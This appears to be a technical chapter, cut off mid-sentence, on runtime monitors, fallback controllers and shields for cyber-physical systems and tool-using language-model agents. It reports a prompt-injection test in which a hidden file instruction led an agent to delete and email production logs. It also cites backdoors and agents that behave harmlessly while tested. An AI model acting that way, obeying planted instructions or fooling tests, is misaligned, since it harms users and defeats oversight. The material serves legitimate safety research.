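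Runtime assurance is a broader term for systems that change unsafe commands before they reach the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version. The decision module calculates where the proposed action would take the system in one step, and accepts the action if the fallback could keep the system safe from there. Otherwise the fallback acts immediately. So if the fallback could keep the system safe at the start, it can do so at every later step. For the carriage at a measured 1.0 m/s, the decision module would accept any action up to the 1.848 m limit from the braking calculation.

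As with ModelPlex, this argument holds for any main controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, and that the main controller still needs some testing of its own.

Engineers can compute the safe states in advance or have the decision module simulate the fallback while the system runs. Simulation is more practical for complex systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable further into the future. The simulation also has to end in a state where the system can remain safely, such as a car stopping, an aeroplane circling or a spacecraft entering a safe orbit.

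Simulation makes it possible to use an unverified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses no internal information about either controller. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback keeps generating manoeuvres that end in a safe state, and the monitor simulates each one. If a new manoeuvre fails, the system can still carry out the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with one another, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The guarantee still requires an accurate model of how the aircraft fly.

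The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it does this as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may cause the same danger again, and the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Some systems keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the system has to be stable as well as safe before the main controller resumes.

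Recent designs apply Simplex to more than the low-level controls. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses it for perception, where a learned system and a safety system can cooperate. *GURU* (2026) uses it for a hierarchy of learned agents in engineering and operations. Its fallbacks are tested algorithms, such as a solver or a program that avoids other aircraft, and a rules engine decides when to use them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats the whole chain from perception to planning as the supervised controller, and points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job. A delivery robot's fallback, for example, may only need to park the robot.

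### The rescue of an F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a human, and the system needed only the aircraft's motion and a map of the terrain, with no information about whether he was conscious.

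### The Safe-visor experiment

A fallback controller can keep a system safe by being in control almost all the time. *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened with a system called Safe-visor. A quadrotor had to follow a ground vehicle for one minute, staying within 0.5 m of it on both the north–south and east–west axes. The design treated the vehicle as an opponent, so the guarantee covers any manoeuvre within the vehicle's acceleration limit.

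Ten times a second, a supervisor estimates the probability that the run will break the rule if the quadrotor carries out the next command and the fallback then takes over. It accepts the command if this probability is at most 1%. The estimate also includes the risk from earlier steps, so the 1% limit applies to the whole run on each axis.

| | Commands accepted | Runs that kept the rule with Safe-visor | Runs that kept it without |
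|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, east–west | 70.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulation, north–south | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Real quadrotor, east–west | 2.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Real quadrotor, north–south | 8.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

The simulation covered 100,000 variations of the random disturbances and used a controller that chose its commands at random. The result is strong evidence that the supervisor and fallback work if the simulated physics is right.

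The real quadrotor used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In the published flight, the quadrotor stayed inside the permitted region with Safe-visor but left it when Safe-visor was off. But the fallback issued more than 90% of the commands on each axis, so the flight mainly demonstrated the fallback. Zhong and colleagues explain that the learned controller performed worse than in simulation because the model used for training didn't match the real machine. A single flight also can't confirm a 1% limit on the probability of failure. The supervisor received the quadrotor's position and speed from an external motion-capture system, which most outdoor drones don't have.

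### Controllers that must submit evidence

All these monitors take the state of the plant and its surroundings as input. A self-driving car gets much of this information from neural networks that interpret camera images and laser scans. If a network misses a pedestrian, even a fully verified monitor may let the car keep driving.

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception software, but concluded that this wouldn't work. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. These goals are hard to meet together in snow, for example, because laser pulses reflect off snowflakes as well as obstacles. A simple monitor may therefore brake for snow on an empty road. If it ignores a small number of nearby reflections, it may also ignore a motorcycle. Software that reliably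 distinguishes snow from a motorcycle would be too complex to verify.

Under certified control, the main controller has to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, each with a digital signature from the sensor that produced it. The controller can choose which readings to include, but it can't invent them. The signature must also cover the time of the reading, so that the controller can't reuse old readings from an empty road.

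To continue driving, the controller submits a certificate made up of laser readings from across the lane ahead, leaving out those it classifies as snowflakes. The monitor checks that every point is further away than the stopping distance, that the points span the lane from edge to edge and from top to bottom, and that the gaps between them are small. Because each laser pulse travelled freely to the point where it was reflected, the readings together rule out any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than the largest gaps. If the controller leaves out the reflections from such an obstacle, the resulting gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

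Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead despite the confetti. When the team altered the controller to filter out the cables, the monitor did not let the car continue.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the team proved by hand that it was correct. The controller code needed to produce the certificate had 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them from two software libraries. This code does not have to be trusted, but safety still depends on the sensors, the low-level controls, the brakes and steering, and the monitor.

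The monitor doesn't use the controller's internal state, but the controller must be designed to produce certificates. A single neural network that turns images directly into steering commands might be unable to produce them. The method also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin pole. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate, the car brakes even when the road is clear.

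### What a monitor can enforce

Preventing a violation, unlike detecting one, requires some control over the system. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that check each step of a program before it happens and halt the program if the step is forbidden. He represented them as state machines called security automata. For the rule "send nothing after reading a secret file", the automaton needs two states. It starts in one that allows every step and moves to the other when the program reads a secret file. In the second state, it halts the program if it tries to send anything.

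Schneider showed that monitors that can only halt a system can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce "the robot docks at some time", because halting a robot doesn't make it dock.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "the robot docks within 60 seconds". This rule is broken when the sixtieth second passes before the robot has docked, and a monitor can't stop time from passing. To account for this, David Basin and colleagues later distinguished actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule by blocking actions only if no event that it can merely observe can turn a record that keeps the rule into one that breaks it.

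The fence rule fails this test. The monitor can block an acceleration command, but it can't block the carriage's movement across the fence, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that the carriage must always be able to stop before the fence. Blocking commands isn't enough to enforce this rule either, because a carriage that receives no commands keeps rolling. The monitor has to add a braking command of its own. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied such monitors for software and called them edit automata. These can insert and suppress actions as well as halt a program.

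The same distinction explains why a robot's contact rules become speed limits. A monitor can slow the robot, but it can't stop a worker's hand from moving into the robot's path. For a software agent, a gateway can hold back a command to delete a file, but it can only observe the arrival of an email that tells the agent to delete it. The gateway also can't block a reply that the agent has already sent.

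### False alarms, delay and failed fallbacks

Operators may turn off a monitor that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". To find out what pilots would consider interference, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained in which a pull-up could still succeed.

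The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to keep it from closing on someone. But an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause an accident.

A monitor that waits until the last moment to switch controllers leaves no time for delays. For the carriage at a measured 1.0 m/s, the limit of 1.848 m assumes that full braking begins within 0.01 s. If detecting the danger and switching controllers took 0.1 s, during which the main controller might still accelerate, the fallback would have to take over at 1.61 m. This would shorten the usable rail by 24 cm, and many of the extra interventions would be unnecessary.

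The fallback also has to work when the monitor switches to it. Two copies of the same program usually fail in the same way, so *GURU* and *Synergistic Simplex* recommend different designs for the main controller and the fallback. Different designs don't help if both controllers depend on a physical part that fails, such as the carriage's brake.

Sometimes the fallback would be dangerous. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene during refuelling in the air, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a system it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection. Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone that is about to hit the ground and about to cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most serious danger first may avoid the ground by flying through the geofence. A single fallback that accounts for both dangers can look for a manoeuvre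 that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and verify.

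## Shields that restrict actions before they are taken

A shield removes the dangerous options and leaves the main controller free to choose among the rest, whereas a fallback controller takes over completely even if only one option was dangerous. To build a shield, engineers first compute all the states from which the system can still stay safe. The shield then allows only actions that can't lead out of this set.

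### Computing a shield

Suppose a robot is in a row of six cells. There is a wall to the left of cell 1, cell 5 is icy, and cell 6 is a drop that the robot must never reach. The robot can wait or move one cell left or right, but when it moves right it may slip and go two cells. On the ice, any action may send it into cell 6.

One can treat this as a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions and an opponent decides whether it slips. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of cells where the robot may end up if it takes action $a$ in cell $s$. The calculation starts with the cells that the rule permits, $W_0 = \{1,2,3,4,5\}$, and keeps only those with at least one action that can't lead out of the set:

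$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

The first round removes cell 5, because every action there may lead to cell 6. The second round removes nothing, because the robot can wait in any of the remaining cells. These cells, $\{1,2,3,4\}$, are called the winning region, which is the largest controlled invariant set, here for a system with finitely many states.

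The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region. In these four cells, the robot may always wait or move left. It may move right from cells 1 and 2, but not from cell 3, where a slip would carry it onto the ice, or from cell 4, where even a normal step would.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its actions, so the same shield works whether the robot is controlled by a hand-written program, a neural network or a person trying to sabotage it remotely. But the calculation relies on assumptions about where each action may lead. If the robot could slip three cells, moving right from cell 2 might take it onto the ice, and this shield would still allow that move.

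### From traffic lights to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Its example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green lights at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs, and changes an output only if it would break one of these rules. Unlike Schneider's monitors, the shield can't halt the controller, because the lights must always show a signal.

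After a correction, the shield may be unable to determine which rule applies next. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The controller should have output either green for the farm road alone or red for both, and what it may do next depends on which. The shield tracks both possibilities and uses later outputs to rule one out. If the controller then gives the highway a green light, the shield drops the first possibility, because that output is allowed only after red for both. Bloem and colleagues also limit how long the shield may keep changing outputs after a violation. If a second violation occurs within that time, the shield enforces only the rules and stops trying to stay close to the controller's choices.

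This shield needs no model of the plant, because its rules concern only signals that the controller receives and sends. The rule about the drop concerns the robot's position, so a shield for it needs a model of how actions change the position. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues added such a model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), when they applied shields to programs that learn by trial and error. The model can be coarse, with finitely many states even if the real system has infinitely many, but it has to be conservative. For the carriage, engineers could divide the positions and speeds into ranges, as long as the model includes every range that the carriage might enter next.

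Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. It can give the learning program a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second version also works with a controller that cannot receive a list.

### When the shield can't see the state

Now suppose that the robot's only sensor shows whether it is touching the wall. The sensor reads "wall" in cell 1 and "clear" everywhere else. The shield then has to track the belief support $B$, the set of cells where the robot might be. After an action $a$ and a reading $z$, the new support is

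$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z \,\}$$

The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every cell in the support. If the robot starts in cell 1, four supports can occur:

| Support | Allowed actions | Support after moving left | Support after moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | Wait, left, right | {1} | {2, 3} |
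| {2, 3} | Wait, left | {1} if the reading is "wall", {2} if it is "clear" | Blocked |
| {2} | Wait, left, right | {1} | {3, 4} |
| {3, 4} | Wait, left | {2, 3} | Blocked |

After one move to the right, the robot may be in cell 2 or cell 3. The shield blocks a second move to the right because that move would be unsafe from cell 3. If the robot steps back and the sensor still reads "clear", the robot must be in cell 2, and the shield lets it move right. The latest reading is the same before and after the step back, so a shield without memory couldn't distinguish the two situations.

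An allowed action must also leave at least one safe action for the next step. This is easy here because waiting is safe in all of the first four cells, but it isn't always possible, as the system that drifts away from zero showed. Computing the shield therefore means solving the same game with supports in place of cells, removing every support from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining one.

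A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model with hidden states and random outcomes. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that every subset of a winning support in such a model is also winning. The shield can therefore use a larger support than necessary and still be safe, although it will block more actions.

### Why the probabilities don't matter

The shield for the six cells didn't need the probability of a slip. According to a theorem in the same paper, the same is true of any rule that requires the system to avoid specified states with certainty and, optionally, to reach a goal with probability one. If two probability distributions assign nonzero probability to the same states, a controller can guarantee the rule from both or from neither.

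For the part about avoiding states, a strategy has zero probability of reaching the drop only if no possible sequence of moves leads there from any state in the support. Changing a probability from one half to one in a million doesn't make any sequence impossible or create a new one. The shield therefore blocks a second move to the right even if the robot slips only once in a million moves, whereas a monitor that estimates risk might accept it.

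The number of supports is the main obstacle to computing such shields. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty supports, which is 63 for the six cells and about 137 billion for 37 states. In the worst case, the time to decide whether a winning strategy exists grows exponentially with the size of the model. In practice, programs can avoid listing all supports by looking for a winning region that is large enough to be useful, even if it isn't the largest. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses such smaller regions for a planner that works out its actions during the run. Every support in the region must have some path to the goal that stays inside the region.

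*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) examines what a shield can guarantee with a partial model. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, which make the shield stricter, but it must include every real transition, because leaving one out can make the shield unsafe. If the system also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an invented one might be the only route to the goal.

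Even with an exact model, a shield can't make the robot reach a goal. The shield in the table would let it wait in cell 1 forever. Carr and colleagues show that the robot will eventually arrive if it keeps trying every action that the shield allows, but they can't say how long this will take.

### Six simulated worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid worlds:

| World | Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
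|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze with traps, from an uncertain start | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross the grid without running out of energy | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Cross the grid without meeting patrols | 5,976 | 167 s |

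They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, and counted the episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule. These are averages over the six worlds:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

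The absence of violations confirms that the software worked, but it doesn't show that shields would do as well on real machines. The simulated worlds had exactly the transitions in the model, so the theorem already ruled out violations. The experiment is more informative about learning. Telling unshielded agents where they might be, by giving them the belief support as an extra input, didn't stop them from breaking the rule. Agents whose shield was gradually removed mostly kept to the rule, but were no longer guaranteed to.

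Shields also helped agents learn faster. In Obstacle, an agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 with one. The benefit was smaller in Evade, where random choices led to the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. In Refuel, the shield could make results worse if episodes were very short. It sent the rover back to recharge whenever there was any chance of running out of energy, while an unshielded rover kept going despite the risk and often arrived in under 13 steps.

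### Splitting a shield into parts

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a large model into smaller ones and compute a shield for each. A grid, for example, might be divided into quarters. Each part also includes the states just outside it that the agent could enter in one step, so that its shield can block a step into danger across the border. During the run, the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that this prevents every violation, provided the parts together cover all the states and starting positions.

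In Intercept on a 10 by 10 grid, with 9,690 states, a single shield took 1,861 seconds to compute and the divided one took 450. On a 16 by 16 grid, with 49,235 states, the single shield was not finished within 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), while the divided one took 4,601 seconds.

The paper claims that this method handles models a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but the gain in its own figures is smaller. In each world, the largest model with a stated size has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest one for which the single shield worked. The only exception is a version of Evade with too many states for the program to finish counting.

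Agents with divided shields never broke the rule in the experiments. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for those without any. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95%. The violation counts for unshielded agents probably don't come from a new experiment, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six worlds and this one used four.

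### Readings that may be wrong

A belief-support shield can handle unreliable sensors only if its model includes every reading that each state could produce. In the row of cells, a single sensor error that the model omits can make the shield fail. Suppose the support is {2, 3} and the robot is really in cell 3. It moves left to cell 2, and the sensor wrongly reads "wall", so the support becomes {1}. The shield lets the robot move right, and it slips to cell 4 while the support becomes {2, 3}. The robot then moves left to cell 3, the sensor correctly reads "clear", and the support becomes {2}. The shield allows another move to the right, and a second slip puts the robot on the ice, even though none of the readings contradicted the model.

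If the model had included false "wall" readings, the support would have been {1, 2} after the error and {2, 3} before the last move, so the shield would have blocked that move. A camera with a neural network is much harder to model because nobody can list all the mistakes the network might make. An engineer could assume that any reading can occur in any state, but then the readings would never rule out any state. The robot in the row of cells could still find its position by moving left until it had to be at the wall, but most machines have no wall they can use this way.

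### Learned states

For some rules, the states are hard to define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. A usable model would have to describe the arm, the soft bag and every sweet in it. Instead, they trained a network, called a world model, to compress camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and to predict how an action changes it. A second network, trained on labelled images, gives each latent state a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if sweets have already spilled.

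The safety filter then estimates the best score that the robot can still preserve:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(z')] \,\big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's predictions. This value has the same form as the one used earlier for the pendulum, but a learning algorithm approximates it inside the world model. If a proposed action would bring $V$ below a threshold, the filter replaces it with an action from its own safety policy.

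In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues could compare the filter's classifications with the exact answer. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where avoiding it was possible. In a simulated task with wooden blocks, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot knocked over a block from 36% to 20%.

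For the real robot, they recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. They tested the filter with a controller trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so its training data contained no spills. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. The same filter worked with a human operator, and it didn't interfere with a well-trained controller.

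In the experiments with sweets, the filter was observable-only because it computed $z$ from images and actions with its own network and used nothing from inside the controllers. In the task with blocks, however, the filter and the controller shared one world model, so the filter used part of the controller's internal state. An auditor who wants an independent check should therefore train a separate world model.

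Training can also require information that isn't in the record. In both simulated tasks, the labels came from the simulator's true state, which no sensor on a real machine would show. For the sweets, people looked at the images and assigned the labels.

The larger difference from a belief-support shield is the guarantee. The latent state is a single estimate rather than the set of all states that fit the record, so a positive $V$ doesn't amount to the verdict "satisfied". Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the training data. When they trained a world model on drives without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error was cautious, but if the training data lacked a particular danger, the filter could classify unsafe states as safe.

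### Language-model agents with tools

Software agents act through tool calls such as reading a file or sending an email. Some calls can't be undone, so a shield has to check them before they run. Baheri and Wei (2026) build such a shield from an agent's logs in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*.

They first reduce the transcript $h$ (every prompt, call and reply so far) to answers to a few yes-or-no questions. In their file-system example, the questions are whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, has received confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. Together, the answers form the abstract state $s$. One action, HALT, is always available and hands the task to a human.

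The method depends on the assumption that the abstract state and the action fix the probabilities of what happens next:

$$\Pr(s' \mid h, a) = \Pr(s' \mid g, a)$$

This must hold for any two transcripts $h$ and $g$ with the same abstract state, where $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next abstract state. The agent may use the whole transcript to choose its action, but after that the rest of the transcript must not affect the result. The probabilities also can't depend on which agent is acting. The first condition could fail if, for example, the agent writes to a script that a scheduled job runs at midnight. If none of the questions covers what the agent wrote, two transcripts with the same abstract state could have very different consequences.

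Baheri and Wei estimate the probabilities from logs and allow for error. Suppose the logs contain $n$ usable observations of an action in a given state, with $k$ possible outcomes. With confidence $1-\delta$, the differences between the estimated and true probabilities then add up to at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k - 2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

for all $R$ combinations of state and action at once. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 100 combinations and 95% confidence, $\beta$ is about 0.064, so each probability is off by at most about 0.032. If an action has too few observations, the method treats any probabilities for its possible outcomes as credible.

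The next step is to calculate the highest possible risk of harm within $k$ further calls:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \text{ allowed in } s}\;\; \max_{q \text{ credible}}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

The value is 1 in states where harm has occurred and 0 after HALT. The first maximum covers every agent that obeys the shield, including a malicious one, and the second covers every set of probabilities $q$ that the logs don't rule out. If the risk at the start is above a chosen limit, the program blocks more actions until the risk is within the limit. Unlike the shields for the grid worlds, this one permits a small probability of harm. The guarantee still holds if the operator replaces the language model, as long as the tools, permissions and surroundings stay the same.

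On a grid where the true probabilities were known, a shield with a budget of 10% certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei repeated the calculation with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the certified limit held every time. However, the shield was so cautious that it blocked about half of all state–action combinations.

In the file-system test, the logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact blocked nothing and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent running under it caused harm every time. The new shield blocked 4.2% of combinations, and the adversarial agent never caused harm. The new shield didn't need examples of harm because it assumed the worst about actions that the logs didn't cover. But someone still has to list what each call can return, and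 the guarantee is invalid if the list leaves out a possible outcome.

The team then tested the same shield on the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. In 39 of the 150 episodes for each controller, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out by email. Without the shield, this attack succeeded against the largest model in 31 of the 39 episodes. With it, none of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The largest model completed its task in 55.3% of episodes with or without the shield. A smaller one improved from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because a refusal led it to get the confirmation it had skipped.

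These results are encouraging for a small sandbox that the team designed with six tools. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, but a stronger one wouldn't weaken the guarantee as long as the assumptions held. Those assumptions are harder to establish for a real computer, where one command can do thousands of different things.

Logs can be used to test, but not confirm, the main assumption that the current abstract state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Baheri and Wei checked whether the previous abstract state also helped to predict the next one. They found no sign that it did in the file system until they removed the question about confirmation, after which 4 of 7 testable combinations failed. The test can't detect dependence on anything further back in the transcript.

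A small departure from the assumption can also greatly increase the certified risk. If the true probabilities vary by up to $\eta$ between transcripts with the same abstract state, the certified risk may rise by up to $T\eta/2$ over $T$ calls. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, which could easily have been due to chance. Allowing for a real difference of that size over ten calls could add 0.4 to the certified risk, eight times the budget of 0.05.

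### Audit, monitor and shield compared

All three ways of using a record can treat the controller as a black box. They differ in how much knowledge of the plant they require and in what they can do about a dangerous action.

| | Passive audit | Monitor with fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | Sensor errors and limits on change between readings | How the plant moves until the fallback has made it safe | Every state an action may lead to and, if states are hidden, every reading a state may produce |
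| Data needed | The record, which can arrive after the run | Current readings, early enough to act on | Current readings or the belief support, and control over each action before it takes effect |
| Power to intervene | None | Takes control away from the main controller | Blocks or replaces single actions |
| Guarantee if the assumptions hold | A correct verdict on this run, which may be "unknown" | The rule holds on every run that starts where the fallback can keep it | The rule holds on every run that starts in the winning region, or fails with at most a stated probability |
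| Typical failure | Finds the violation after the harm is done | Switches too late or too often, or the fallback itself fails | The model lacks a transition or reading that occurs, or the shield blocks so much that the task fails |

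## What a clean record says about the controller itself

A monitor or a shield can keep a carriage behind its fence even if the controller is bad. Operators and regulators often want to know about the controller too, and they tend to argue from a long record without violations to the conclusion that the controller is safe. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The log contains everything the controller read and did, and nobody has altered it.
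2. The readings in the log are true, within their error bounds.
3. So the recorded runs kept the rule.
4. The controller kept the rule by itself, without help from a monitor or a shield.
5. Future runs will be like the recorded ones.
6. So the controller will go on keeping the rule.

The step from past runs to future ones is the weakest, and it would be weak even with a perfect log.

### How much 3,000 clean runs prove

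Suppose that a controller breaks the rule in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest plausible failure rate, we set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, we can therefore be 95% confident that the controller fails in less than about 0.1% of runs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of that length would be clean. The exact number of clean runs needed is 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Short records prove very little, yet some operators let a software agent perform an action unattended after approving it ten times without a problem. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that ten clean approvals can't exclude a failure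 rate of 25.9% at 95% confidence.

Even a violation rate of 0.1% may be too high, because a thousand carriages each making one run a day would average one violation a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. A single violation raises the number of runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% from 3,000 to about 4,700. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that, in road tests of self-driving cars, one more failure greatly increases the number of runs needed.

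The formula also depends on what counts as a run. The carriage's log gains a hundred lines a second, so counting each line as a trial would wrongly give 3,000 clean trials after half a minute. Separate runs can depend on each other too. If an operator tests a carriage 100 times in each of 30 rooms, and the controller always does the same thing in the same room, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between successive decisions of driving software as an approximation at best.

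An auditor should also ask whether the supplier ran other test series. A controller that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a supplier tests 20 such controllers separately, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean record, and the supplier could submit only that record.

The count also applies only to the system that produced the runs. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence be labelled with the exact configuration tested, the parts it depends on and an expiry date, so that a change to the system cancels only the evidence it affects. No one has yet tested whether this improves decisions. The idea is hard to apply to a neural network because retraining can change its response to any input, so the safest course after retraining is to restart the count.

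### Two controllers with the same record

Suppose controller A always brakes in time to avoid the fence. Controller B does the same unless the front force sensor reads between 30 and 31 N while the carriage is moving forwards, in which case it stops braking and hits the fence. At the test site, such a reading occurs in one run in 10,000.

B has a 74% chance of producing 3,000 clean runs. The records of A and B then look alike, and the bound of 0.1% is true of both, because B fails in only 0.01% of runs. If the operator moves the carriage to a factory where workers often lean on it, and the reading occurs in one run in ten, B's failure rate rises to 10%. The earlier bound was correct for the test site, but it doesn't apply to the factory because the test runs didn't represent conditions there.

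If the reading never occurred at the test site, the record doesn't show how either controller responds to it. More runs at the same site wouldn't help. A tester could try unusual readings on purpose, but B's trigger might be a particular sequence of four readings. With 100 possible values for each reading, there are 100 million sequences to try.

Some triggers are deliberate. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a trained model misbehave, and anyone who knows the trigger can cause a rare failure at will. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests based only on inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

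A controller might also behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly during it, or stay harmless until a date when they are already in use. A record that ends before that date can't show what happens after it. That an agent acts the same whether or not it is being tested is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs, so no single run can refute it.

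### When something else kept the rule

A record can also be clean because a fallback controller or a shield prevented violations. In the Safe-visor flight, for example, the fallback issued most of the commands. The log should therefore contain both the actions the main controller proposed and the actions that reached the motors.

Even with the proposals, an auditor has to work out what would have happened without the intervention. If a monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct the missing outcome from data recorded before the intervention, and that the result depends on the model used.

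They also study logs that record how often a safety monitor was wrong but not in which way. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes: two unnecessary interventions and two failures to intervene. If the log contains only the total of four, an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. They show that even cautious assumptions about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

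### When the readings are false

The carriage's position sensor has so far been wrong by at most 2 cm. A sensor that is broken, or that someone has tampered with, can be wrong by any amount. Part II of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) defines when such false data are undetectable. If $y(x_0, a, t)$ stands for the readings at time $t$ from starting state $x_0$ with falsification $a$, then $a$ is undetectable if there are starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that

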